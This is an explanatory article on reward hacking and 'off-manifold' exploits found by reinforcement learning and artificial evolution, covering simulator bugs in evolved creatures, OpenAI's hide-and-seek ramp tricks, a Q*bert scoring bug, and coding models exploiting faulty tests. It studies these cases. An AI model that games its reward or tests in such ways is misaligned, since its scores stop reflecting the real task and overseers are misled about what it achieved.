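# Off-manifold exploits found by reinforcement learning in control and games

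## What is an off-manifold exploit?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to raise a numerical score. The score depends on a physics simulator, a game, an opponent, or a neural network that imitates human judgement. Each of these is reliable only over some range of behaviour, usually the range its makers had in mind or had data on. An off-manifold exploit is behaviour that earns a high score outside that range, where the simulator, opponent or judging network was never accurate. The name comes from a geometric picture in which ordinary data lie on a thin surface, called a manifold, inside a far larger space of possible inputs. Many researchers use "out-of-distribution" to mean much the same thing.

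### How a policy learns

Take an invented example, a simulated one-legged robot that should hop along a track. Twenty times a second the learning program, called the agent, receives the state of the simulation (joint angles, speeds, height above the floor) and chooses an action, here the torque on each motor. The rule that turns states into actions is the policy, usually a neural network. After every action the simulator returns a reward, say the number of centimetres the robot has just moved forward. One run, from the start line until the robot falls or ten seconds pass, is an episode. Training looks for a policy π with the highest expected total reward,

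J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number a little below 1, makes early reward count for slightly more than late reward.

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines on-policy methods as those that evaluate or improve the same policy that is interacting with the environment. Off-policy methods can also learn from other behaviour, such as human demonstrations. For the hopper, on-policy learning begins with random network weights, so the robot twitches and falls over. The program runs a few thousand episodes, adjusts the weights to make the actions that went better than usual more probable, discards the episodes and collects new ones with the changed policy. Casper (2021), in *Efficient and Insidious Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard direction of the adjustment, which without the discounting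 is

∇J(π) = E[ Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) · Âₜ ]

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and Âₜ estimates how much better the outcome was after that action than it usually is from that state. The E averages over episodes that the policy itself produced.

### Surprising, far from the start, or off the manifold

Suppose a simulated robot learns to drag itself along on its knee, which its designers did not expect. If the simulator computed every contact correctly, and a real robot with the same motors could move the same way, the behaviour is surprising but not off-manifold.

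Suppose instead that the robot hops smoothly and fast, exactly as the designers wanted. A policy with random weights would almost never produce ten seconds of good hopping, so the agent has moved very far from its starting behaviour, as it does in all successful learning.

Now suppose the simulator advances time in small steps, and a foot moving fast enough can end up a few centimetres inside the floor between one step and the next. The simulator corrects the overlap by pushing the foot out with an enormous force, which no real floor would do. A robot that stamps at just the right speed is launched down the track and collects a lot of reward. This behaviour is an off-manifold exploit because the reward depends on an error in the simulator itself.

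What counts as wrong depends on the set-up. A robot simulator is wrong where it differs from the physical world. A video game has no outside world to match, so it is wrong where it differs from the rules its programmers meant to implement. A trained opponent is wrong where it departs from competent play, and a reward model (a network trained on human judgements to score behaviour or text) is wrong where its scores differ from the judgements people would give.

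*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), by researchers at Edinburgh and Stanford, makes the idea exact for simulators. Call the rule that determines the next state a transition model. Two transition models T and T′ are exploitable if there are policies π and π′ for which

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) but J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

If T is the simulator and T′ is reality, stamping beats hopping in the simulator but loses to it on a real track. The paper proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies, unless the two models rank all policies in the same order or one of them ranks them all equally. Exploits therefore nearly always exist, but the proof doesn't show whether a given training run would find one.

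Distance from the start and inaccuracy often occur together, so they are easy to confuse. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this overlap. It defines a proxy reward as one that correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that some base policy visits. In one of its examples, a traffic simulator, a few autonomous cars help to regulate a stream of human drivers. The true aim is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. The two correlate well under ordinary driving, but when reinforcement learning optimised the proxy, the correlation broke down and the true reward fell below that of the base policy. The definition allows the proxy and the true reward to differ by any amount on states and actions that the base policy rarely or never visits.

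For a reward model trained on samples from the agent's starting policy, the familiar region and the accurate region are nearly the same. A hand-written physics engine, by contrast, is inaccurate wherever its equations fail, and an untrained agent moving almost at random may reach such a state within the first hour of training.

### A boat that went in circles

The best-known case of a learning agent scoring points in an unintended way is not an off-manifold exploit. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, 2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route but none directly for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock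 over three targets just as they reappeared. Despite catching fire, ramming other boats and going the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

The boat moved as the programmers intended, and the targets gave the points they were supposed to give. DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward, meaning a reward for intermediate steps, which had changed the optimal policy to going in circles. This is a misspecified reward because it rewards the wrong thing even in ordinary, well-simulated behaviour. A rough way to tell the two faults apart is to ask whether the behaviour would still earn its score in a perfect simulator. The boat's behaviour would, but the stamping robot's would not.

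In theory, the line between exploiting a model and reward hacking is less clear. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that one can rewrite an exploit of a wrong transition model as reward hacking in the true environment by choosing a suitable second reward function, while the reverse is not always possible. The test also needs adapting for a reward model, because the reward itself may be inaccurate, and one has to ask whether it fails on ordinary behaviour or only on strange behaviour. Clark and Amodei foresaw failures on strange behaviour. As one remedy, they considered inferring a reward function from many similar games, but warned that if neural networks did the inferring, the result could contain "unnatural" regions of high reward that match no reasonable goal.

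### What a search is looking for

Behaviour of this sort always comes out of a search, and searches differ in what they vary and in what they pay for.

The hopper and the boat came from optimising a task reward. The designers wrote down a score for the job they wanted done and let the program find behaviour that raised the score, and nobody was looking for a flaw. Artificial evolution, which keeps the best-scoring candidates and mutates them, is also this kind of search, though it is not reinforcement learning.

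Reinforcement learning can also use an adversarial objective, which rewards a policy for making a chosen target fail. Casper describes the usual method, which is to freeze a trained agent, the victim, so that it no longer learns, and train a second agent on roughly the negative of the victim's reward. The target does not have to be a player. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses the method to train a policy to write poor answers that a reward model scores highly.

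In games, exploits are hard to separate from ordinary good play. When one side's win is the other's loss, beating a frozen opponent is both an ordinary task and an adversarial objective, so a lopsided score alone is not evidence of an exploit. Casper notes that some researchers call any policy that thwarts its victim adversarial, while others require that it be fitted to that particular victim. Casper's own adversaries, trained in a simulated football game, did about as well against each other's victims as against their own, which suggested that they had only learned to play well against weak opponents.

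Direct input search uses no policy. Training an image classifier normally means adjusting the network's weights while the images stay fixed. To make an adversarial image, Casper explains, one holds the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels, following the gradient towards a wrong answer. Erik Jenner notes in *Reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning* (2022) that when researchers search for the image a classifier rates as most dog-like, the result is not a picture of a dog. Such a search can start from any input and needs no sequence of actions leading to the final one. At each step, the gradient indicates how to change every pixel, including in ways that nobody has tried.

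### The argument from sampling

It is unsurprising when a search aimed at failures finds them. It is less obvious whether ordinary task training also finds them, and there is a reasonable argument that it would not.

The argument starts from the average in the policy-gradient formula. An action that the policy never takes adds no term to this average, so a reward in an unvisited state has no effect on the weights, however large it is. An exploit with probability p under the current policy turns up about once in 1/p episodes, and a training run much shorter than that will probably miss it. Exploits in large spaces seem likely to have a tiny p. If the stamping trick took twenty successive torques, each the one right choice out of ten, a policy choosing at random would perform it about once in 10²⁰ episodes. On this view, a learner that trains on its own samples should stay near states it has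 already visited, and only searches designed to find off-manifold exploits should find them.

The premise has wide support. *Auto-exploration for online reinforcement learning* (2025) observes that, even outside language models, on-policy sampling favours actions that already seem good and rarely or never selects others. *MInTRL* (2026) reports that, with a limited number of samples, on-policy training behaves as if no rewards existed beyond those in the samples. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) calls reinforcement learning a local improvement procedure for the same reason. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) concludes that on-policy learning alone does not reliably introduce useful behaviour that the learner almost never tries.

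In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) prove a theorem about a simplified language model that must produce a sequence of N symbols, where exactly one sequence earns reward. If the starting model already produces that sequence with a reasonable probability α, policy-gradient training can make it nearly certain, and the amount of training needed grows roughly as 1/α. If the starting model does little better than chance, the number of reward queries needed may grow exponentially with N.

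All of these works study useful behaviour, chiefly correct answers. Extending their results to exploits is an inference, though a fair one, since the mathematics does not distinguish a correct answer from a trick that earns the same reward. A more important limitation is that the theorem assumes an all-or-nothing reward. When Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu let the learner check after each symbol whether the sequence is right so far, the exponential dependence on length disappears. The hopper's reward is also incremental, since it accumulates centimetre by centimetre.

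Limited sampling can also leave the defender vulnerable, because an agent gets no practice against behavior it never meets in training. Adam Gleave, who trained adversarial policies against simulated robots, told the podcast AXRP (2020) that agents trained by self-play (against copies of themselves) remained beatable, probably because self-play explores only a small part of the possible policies.

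Among named writers, Alex Turner comes closest to the assumption, although Turner's main thesis is different. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it and does not by itself make an agent care about reward. Turner uses the sampling argument as support. Some theorems guarantee that a learner ends up with the highest-reward policy, but they assume it explores more thoroughly than any real agent does. For example, if there were a hugely rewarding drug on the far side of the world, an algorithm that passes value back from every state to its neighbours would eventually send the agent there, but a real learner that never tried the drug would never be drawn to it. Turner limits the essay to policy-gradient methods and acknowledges not having analysed what pretraining a language model changes. Turner does not dispute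 that an agent that hits its reward button by accident early on will become more likely to hit it again, and advises keeping the button out of reach.

In a companion essay, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* (2022), Turner goes further and calls the search for a training objective that is extremely hard to exploit a red herring, because the objective shapes a network only through gradients on the data the network actually encounters. Turner instead sees adversarial inputs as a danger for a different design, an agent whose own purpose is to find plans that an evaluator will rate highly, and is 95% confident that such evaluators will have adversarial inputs. The assumption depends on this distinction between training with an evaluator and searching for its errors. Neither essay claims that reinforcement learning never finds a bug in a simulator.

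Jenner rejects the distinction. Jenner argues that reinforcement learning constantly pushes agents to exploit the current reward model by getting high reward in some easy way, and that an agent that deliberately plans to do so is only the extreme case. Jenner is less sure that the problem is fundamental for agents that do not plan. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, likewise rates a helper model as more likely to be exploited when it directly supplies the main system's training signal. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, however, coding models learned to exploit faulty tests very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers prompted them to look for exploits.

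A documented case can count against the assumption only if the search optimised an ordinary task reward and the score depended on a simulator, opponent or reward model being wrong. It counts for more if the starting policy would almost never have produced the behaviour, because it is easy to explain how training sampled a trick that a beginner performs by accident. Three questions therefore matter for each case: whether the search varied a policy or the inputs themselves, whether its objective rewarded doing a task or making something fail, and whether the result was merely surprising, far from where the agent began, or outside the region where the source of the score could be trusted.

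## What did evolved creatures find in simulated physics?

Artificial evolution searches by random variation and selection. A programmer chooses how to encode each candidate as data (its genome) and supplies a fitness function, which scores how well the candidate does a job. The computer generates a random population, scores every member, keeps the best, and replaces the rest with altered copies of the survivors. It repeats the scoring and replacement for many generations.

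*Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) shows the best-known results, in which animals built of blocks swim, hop and fight over a cube. Each came from a population of several hundred. The genome described both the body and a small neural network that drove the joints, so shape and movement evolved together. Taylor and Massey rebuilt the system on ordinary PCs in 1999 and 2000 (*Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*). Their populations usually held 300 creatures, the best fifth passed unaltered into the next generation, and a run lasted 50 to 100 generations. A run therefore had at most about 30,000 trials, each lasting 10 to 50 simulated seconds.

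*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, by Lehman, Clune and colleagues including Sims, collects first-hand accounts of most of the documented exploits. It circulated from 2018 and was published in a journal in 2020. In the cases below, the fitness function rewarded a task, such as swimming or landing an aircraft, and nobody was trying to find bugs.

### Falling over is legal

When Sims first tried to evolve walking, he defined a creature's fitness as its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snakelike motion, but the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, and some somersaulted to extend the movement.

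Taller bodies scored higher because their centres moved farther when they fell. A rigid ten-metre pole that topples without its foot slipping moves its centre five metres sideways, which counts as half a metre per second over ten seconds. A twenty-metre pole scores twice that. A real pole would fall the same way, so a perfect simulator would have given the same score. The fault was in the reward, as with the boat in CoastRunners. Sims fixed it by letting each body settle before scoring began.

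Fixing a reward can also open another loophole. As Lehman and colleagues recount, Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most of the creatures were about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7 centimetres, but a few were towers that stood still. Krcah then scored the height reached by whichever block had started lowest, and some scores rose nearly tenfold. The new creatures had a heavy head on a long thin pole. They kicked off, fell head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air, all within the rules of the simulated physics.

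A walking robot in the same collection shows that a bizarre result can occur without any fault. Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to have many gaits to fall back on if it was damaged, so they searched for the fastest gait at every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They assumed that no gait could keep all six feet off the ground all the time. But the search found one that met this specification exactly, in which the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

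### Movement from nowhere

Sims's simulator at first used the Euler method, a simple way of advancing motion in small time steps. It worked well for ordinary movement, but its errors could accumulate when movement was fast. Lehman and colleagues report that some swimming creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, which gave them free energy from these errors and drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

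Creatures evolved for jumping exploited an error in how the simulator handled collisions. When two parts of a creature's body touched corner to corner in a certain way, the simulator threw the whole body into the air. In real physics, the forces between two parts of one body are equal and opposite, so they cannot by themselves move its centre of mass.

In *The Power of Simulation*, a literary studies essay, Hayles similarly describes creatures that grew paddle-like limbs and moved by hitting themselves with them. Hayles attributes this to a bug in how the simulation defined conservation of momentum. The story is second-hand and may describe the same collision error or a separate one, so the version that Sims co-authored is better evidence. In either case, the behaviour was an off-manifold exploit because the creature gained momentum that no real body could have gained.

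Nick Cheney and colleagues later found an exploit similar to that of the invented stamping robot. They were evolving soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator estimated how long each time step could be, and it used longer steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution produced bodies with only a few cells, which made the steps so long that the bottom cells sank into the ground. The simulator's corrections then made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. Cheney's team raised the minimum body size, added damping at the ground and changed the step calculation.

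### How an integration error rewards faster twitching

One can calculate the free energy exactly for a simple case, a weight of unit mass on a frictionless spring. Let x be its displacement, v its velocity and ω its frequency in radians per second. The spring accelerates the weight by −ω²x. The explicit Euler method takes a step of length h using only the values at the start of the step:

x′ = x + hv

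v′ = v − hω²x

The energy is E = ½(v² + ω²x²), which for a real spring never changes. After one Euler step it is

E′ = ½[(v − hω²x)² + ω²(x + hv)²] = E · (1 + (ωh)²)

because the two terms containing the product xv cancel. There is also a geometric way to see this. If one plots v against ωx, the true motion runs round a circle. Each Euler step follows the tangent in a straight line, so it always ends slightly outside the circle.

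At ωh = 0.1 the weight gains 1% of its energy at every step, and its energy doubles in about 70 steps, little more than one full oscillation. With steps of a hundredth of a second, ten seconds of simulation give:

| Oscillations per second | ωh | Energy gained per step | Energy after ten seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.025 | 0.06% | 1.9 times the start |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.25% | 12 times |
| 1.6 | 0.1 | 1% | about 21,000 times |

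A swimmer also loses energy to the water. If drag slows the weight at a rate c, the average factor per step becomes 1 − ch + (ωh)², so the motion grows once ω²h exceeds c. Even well below that point, the error cancels part of the drag, so a creature that twitches slightly faster gains slightly more from it. Small parts probably helped because a lighter part on the same spring oscillates faster. Lehman and colleagues give no frequencies or step lengths for Sims's swimmers, so this calculation illustrates the mechanism and does not reconstruct the experiment.

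No creature had to start twitching violently by luck, which weakens the argument from sampling. A mutation that made a flipper beat a little faster made the creature swim a little faster, so it survived and later mutations built on that change. Selection for the task reward itself, distance swum, moved the creatures step by step into the region where the simulator was wrong.

Other exploits were easy to find. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller for the cable that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied a force so large that the number overflowed and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded a gentle landing. This is good evidence that a task reward can favour behaviour that exploits errors in a simulator. But although the behaviour was very far from good braking,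 it was close to where the search began, so it is poor evidence that a search can find distant exploits.

Fixing one flaw in a simulator may achieve little. William Punch and a group of physicists used evolution to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, with a well-vetted model of the forces between atoms. Evolution placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists patched the model, but the next run produced another arrangement that scored very well and broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

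### What a collection of anecdotes can support

Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, which they call a "greatest hits" collection. The collection leaves out runs in which nothing odd happened, and nobody counted the runs that the stories came from, so it can't be used to estimate how often evolution finds bugs.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because researchers usually fix a bug, rerun the experiment and publish only the final success, so many exploits have probably left no trace. Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise is common in digital evolution, and they suggest a future survey of practitioners. They may well be right, but 32 selected stories can't establish it. They also judge that the most common cause of surprise is probably rewarding the wrong thing, so the bug stories are probably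 not typical even of the surprises.

Taylor and Massey provide a partial check, because they were trying to build creatures and were not responding to a call for anecdotes. They used a commercial physics engine with a different method for handling joints. Creatures still evolved that moved too forcefully for the engine, whose errors grew until the body parts flew off in random directions. Taylor and Massey had to count the engine's warnings and abort any creature that triggered too many. They treated these explosions as simulation failures, not winning tricks, so their report is evidence that evolution reaches states the engine simulates inaccurately, but only indirect evidence that creatures benefit from those errors. After trying other engines, they expected any evolutionary system of this kind to need such checks. Sims had gone further, in a passage that Hayles quotes, and warned that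 evolving creatures will inevitably exploit any bug that leaks energy, even a rounding error. These judgements deserve some weight because they come from people who had watched many runs, but they are not counts of how often exploits occurred.

### Is evolution evidence about reinforcement learning?

The evolved creatures' exploits are at least evidence against the broad form of the assumption, that only a search aimed at failures finds off-manifold exploits. Evolution gets information about the simulator only from the scores of the candidates it runs. It has no access to the code and no gradient showing how to change a state to make the physics fail. On-policy reinforcement learning has the same limits, except that it usually receives a reward after every action as well as the total.

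These cases are weaker evidence about reinforcement learning because evolution could change the creatures' bodies. Cheney's robots got their long time steps by evolving to have fewer cells, which a policy controlling a fixed robot cannot do. Twitching requires only movement, but Sims's creatures could also evolve body parts that suited it.

Evolution also began with hundreds of random creatures and had no competent behaviour to stay near, while a policy that already does its task well mostly samples small variations on that behaviour. A rare accident has a better chance of lasting in a population. In Taylor and Massey's system, one lucky creature in the top fifth survived unchanged, whereas an on-policy learner makes an adjustment after a lucky episode and then discards the episode.

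These differences are matters of degree, and some methods fall in between. Ha (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design*, used a policy-gradient method that samples network weights and leg dimensions together. In each generation it drew 192 sets from a bell-shaped distribution, ran each one 16 times, and shifted the distribution towards the sets that had scored well. Ha notes that evolution strategies that do not carry their best individuals over unchanged are closely based on the same method. Evolution strategies also found a scoring bug in the Atari game Q*bert.

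*Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution* (2021) used evolution to choose the bodies and reinforcement learning to train each one to move. The paper reports that episodes had to end whenever an agent fell. Without that rule, almost all the agents would have dropped to the ground immediately and moved like snakes. Like Sims's falling towers, they would have obeyed the simulated physics while earning a reward that depended only on forward progress.

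Ha allowed each leg dimension of a simulated four-legged walker to change by at most 75% of its original value. The walker's average score over ten runs rose from 3,139 to 5,267, mostly with longer and thinner legs. Ha warns that searching over body shapes can easily produce unusable designs that exploit the simulation, and that this method might also produce unrealistic designs without the limit.

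## What did reinforcement learning find in physics engines and video games?

Sims's creatures could evolve new bodies as well as new movements. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, the agents' bodies stayed fixed, and ordinary on-policy reinforcement learning on a very large scale changed only their policy. The agents found moves their designers had not foreseen and also found errors in the physics engine.

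### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues built a hide-and-seek game in MuJoCo, a physics engine common in robotics research. Each episode had one to three hiders and one to three seekers, all simulated as spheres, in an arena with three to nine movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. An agent could push itself in any horizontal direction, turn, grab an object in front of it, and lock an object so that only its own team could unlock it. An episode lasted 240 time steps. For the first 96, nobody earned reward and the seekers could not move, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

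After that, the hiders received +1 at each step if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. An agent that strayed too far outside the play area, an 18-metre square, received −10. Agents received no reward for touching boxes or ramps.

The training algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that several later cases also use. It maximises

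L = E[ min( ρₜÂₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Âₜ ) ]

Here ρₜ is the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and Âₜ again estimates how much better the outcome was than usual. The clip function keeps ρₜ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Once a good action has become more probable by the fraction ε, raising its probability further doesn't increase the objective until the agents have played new episodes, so the policy moves in small steps. The agents trained by self-play, and in the main experiments they all used the same network.

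Six stages of strategy followed. Baker and colleagues give the episode counts for the first five, and Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* gives the count for the sixth.

| Stage | Side that gained | Total episodes when it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | both | early in training |
| Building forts from boxes | hiders | 25 million |
| Using ramps to get into forts | seekers | 100 million |
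| Locking the ramps far away | hiders | 110 million |
| Box surfing | seekers | 380 million |
| Locking all the boxes first | hiders | 458 million |

The researchers thought locking the ramps would be the last stage, because it seemed to take away the seekers' only tool. About 270 million episodes later, the seekers found another use for the locked ramps. A seeker dragged a box to a ramp, climbed the ramp, stepped onto the box, grabbed the box beneath it and pushed itself towards the fort. The seeker and box slid across the floor together, and the seeker jumped in over the wall. By then training had covered about 90 billion time steps, and a run that stopped at 200 million episodes would not have shown this surfing.

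Batch size and the variety of layouts both affected which stages the agents reached. OpenAI reports that with batches a quarter or an eighth of the usual size, agents never reached the ramp-locking stage in the episodes allotted. When Baker and colleagues fixed the layout and removed the walls, only two stages appeared. Random layouts made the task broader and also seem to have helped the agents discover how to use tools.

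### Which of the tricks broke the physics?

Forts and ramps were ordinary tool use, but another equally legal strategy surprised the team. In a variant where hiders had to protect food, they pushed the immobile seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and walled them in with long boxes.

OpenAI also published videos of stranger behaviour, and the technology site Packt Hub reproduces their captions. Before the researchers added a penalty for leaving the play area, hiders in rare cases took a box and ran away with it endlessly. The engine simulated this correctly, but the reward was misspecified because running away is an effective way to stay out of sight.

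Two tricks with ramps were different. Hiders learned to exploit the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area. They pushed the ramps through the outer walls at certain angles, according to Benson in *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek*. Seekers learned to launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. The caption doesn't explain the launch, but the most likely cause is an overlap between solid objects, as with the invented stamping robot. A solid ramp cannot pass through a solid wall in the real world or in the game as its designers intended it, so removing the ramps was an off-manifold exploit, and the launch very probably was too.

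Box surfing is harder to classify. The movement action applied a force to the agent whether or not it was touching the ground, and MuJoCo correctly computed the result. The game's rules therefore allowed surfing, but a real person standing on a crate can't drive it along by pulling on it, because their feet push back just as hard. Baker and colleagues list surfing among the "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment", separately from inaccuracies of the physics simulation. OpenAI was less careful in a tweet quoted by The Sociable, which described the whole series of strategies as ending with agents using tools "to break our simulated physics".

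The evidence for the ramp tricks is weaker than for the six stages. It consists of videos and a sentence or two about each trick, whereas the six stages are supported by plots of reward and object movement over three training runs. The ramp tricks still count against the assumption that only a search for failures finds such exploits. Each team had an incentive to make the other fail, because one side's gain was the other's loss, but the opponents kept learning, and no agent was rewarded for making the engine fail.

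It is unclear how far the ramp tricks were from ordinary play. They required particular angles, which a beginner would seldom find on purpose. However, hiders who routinely dragged ramps to the edge of the arena would have knocked them against the outer walls very often, so accidental successes may not have been rare.

### A jackpot in Q*bert and a key in Montezuma's Revenge

The Atari game Q*bert, in which the player hops between platforms and avoids enemies, apparently has a bug that awards a huge number of points. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained networks to play the game from the screen image, using a simple evolution strategy from the 1970s.

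The method starts with random weights and uses no demonstrations. In each round it makes 798 copies of a network with about 1.7 million weights, adds random noise to each copy and lets each play one game. It then ranks the copies by score and moves the weights towards a weighted average of the best 50. Each of the three training runs took ten hours on 400 processors.

In one solution the agent finished the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. The platforms began to blink and the score rose to nearly a million points before the episode's time limit, but the game did not advance to the second round. Chrabaszcz and colleagues do not know why. The trick often failed, and the same network scored low in 22 of 30 test games. It still averaged about 263,000 over the 30 games, while the other two training runs averaged about 16,700 and 5,100.

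A second solution looked just as odd but did not rely on a bug. The agent waited until an enemy was next to it, then jumped off the platform, and the enemy followed and died. The agent lost a life but earned enough points for the kill to gain a new one, so it repeated the cycle. The scoring rules worked as written, as they did for the boat in CoastRunners.

The Q*bert exploit is good evidence that a search for a high score can find a flaw in a program. It is less direct evidence about on-policy reinforcement learning, because the search added noise to the network's weights rather than to its individual actions.

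Montezuma's Revenge, another Atari game, is much harder to learn by trial and error. The player must go down ladders, along a rope and over a rolling skull to reach the first key, and random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, overcame this difficulty by using one recorded game. They played it themselves, with a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes, and scored 71,500 points.

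The agent trained with PPO and was rewarded only for its game score, not for imitating the recording. Episodes first began near the end of the recording. Each time at least a fifth of the attempts matched the recorded score for the rest of the game, the starting point moved a little earlier, until the agent could play from the beginning.

Starting near the reward and working backwards can take far fewer steps than starting from the beginning. Suppose a reward requires N correct choices in a row between two actions, and any mistake ends the attempt. A random learner that starts from the beginning needs on the order of 2ᴺ steps to reach the reward once. If it starts one choice from the end and works backwards, it needs on the order of N² steps in total. For N = 20, that is about a million steps compared with 400.

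After 50 billion frames, the agent scored 74,500, beating the recording mainly by picking up more diamonds. It also waited long enough for a key to reappear, which let it take a different route from the demonstration. Salimans and Chen had not known that the key could reappear, but they call it a feature of the game, and nothing in their account suggests a programming error. The agent's use of the key was therefore surprising but not an off-manifold exploit. It is also weak evidence of how far reinforcement learning can explore unaided, because the demonstration had already brought the agent to that part of the game.

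*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) reports in an appendix that another search later found a genuine bug in the same game. In a room with a torch and a rolling skull, the agent jumps left from a rope and hits the skull's platform, losing a key but gaining a reward it should not get. The paper used a tree search that branches out from promising states and prioritises those with high uncertainty, so this case also shows that looking for unfamiliar states can be enough to find a bug.

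### Hockey, StarCraft and racing cars

Game companies now use reinforcement learning to look for weaknesses deliberately. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026), Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues at Electronic Arts trained agents to score against the computer-controlled goalkeeper in a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26. Ordinary training tended to settle on one way of scoring, so they trained a series of agents and adapted the reward to make the solutions differ. One experiment produced six exploits, similar in kind to those human testers had found in hours-long sessions.

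The agents were used to find failures, but their task was still to score goals, which is also what a player wants. This makes the task reward as hard to distinguish from an adversarial objective here as in other contests. Human testers found some of the same exploits, which suggests that these exploits were not very far from normal play.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents in a cooperative version of StarCraft II. The designers rewarded the agents for damaging enemy units and their shields, but some enemies' shields grow back. Instead of killing these units, the agents let the shields recover and then damaged them again. This was a fault in the reward, but after the designers fixed it, the agents broke the simulator itself. The paper is a collection of 26 selected anecdotes and a sequel to the collection by Lehman and colleagues. Because the anecdotes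 were selected, neither collection can be used to estimate how common such cases are.

In *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing*, Sivashangaran, Khairnar and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train a small racing car in simulation for 20 million steps. Earlier learned policies had raced well in simulators but slalomed rapidly from side to side on real cars. The researchers attribute this to the way a physics engine advances time in steps, which can let the steering go from one extreme to the other instantly, while a real steering motor needs time to turn the wheels.

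Adding a penalty for steering oscillation eliminated the slaloming on the real car, which also lapped 12 percent faster than a human demonstration on unfamiliar tracks. This is among the clearest recent cases because tests on the real car show which behaviour depended on the simulator. It is also a mild case, since quick steering corrections are part of ordinary driving and the policy only had to make them faster than any motor could.

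### Penalties and corrected contacts

Dharna and colleagues distinguish flaws in a reward, which usually require a new reward, from flaws in an environment, which usually require repairs to the environment. Engineers often adjust the reward in both cases, perhaps because adding a term to a formula is much easier than changing a physics engine or a commercial game.

*A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing* (2025) describes an agent for the driving game Gran Turismo 7. The agent's reward penalised cutting corners and using collisions with barriers to change direction quickly. Hitting barriers this way would wreck a real car. *Visual Imitation Enables Contextual Humanoid Control* (2025) describes training simulated humanoids to copy movements from video. The researchers wanted as few hand-designed reward terms as possible, but they kept two penalties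 to discourage exploiting the simulator's physics.

Such penalties are only indirect evidence of exploits, since a designer may add one as a precaution. Someone must also think of a trick or see it happen before a designer can penalize it. OpenAI's penalty for leaving the arena stopped hiders from running away, but it didn't stop ramps from going through the wall.

If engineers can find the fault in the contact physics, repairing it removes the source of the reward. The audit *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) examined a simulated robot that had to place a can in a basket. In one recorded episode, the can and the basket overlapped by 27.5 millimetres, and the can reached 21.8 metres per second. An unchanged copy of the simulator reproduced the episode exactly over more than 60,000 steps. When the auditors replayed the actions from four recorded episodes in a copy with a repaired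 engine, no overlap exceeded 5 millimetres and the can stayed below 1 metre per second.

The auditors also tested a simpler change. They reduced the distance at which the simulator starts to compute contact forces between two objects, from the usual 10 millimetres for each object to 1 millimetre.

Replaying actions in this way is a good test for an exploit, because a trick that depends on an engine error should stop working once someone fixes the error. An error counts as an exploit only if the agent benefits from it. Of the 37 episodes in which one policy ran into these faults, 21 ended in failure and 16 in success. These results give little sign that the policy had learned to seek the faults out.

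### What randomised physics can and cannot remove

Robot control policies trained in simulation are often hard to transfer to real robots. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* attributes most of the difficulty to motors and communication delays, but adds that errors in simulated ground contact are also a serious problem. Real motors respond late and have limited peak force. Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025) explain in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* that if the simulator leaves this out, training often favours movements that are too aggressive or badly timed, and they become unstable on the robot.

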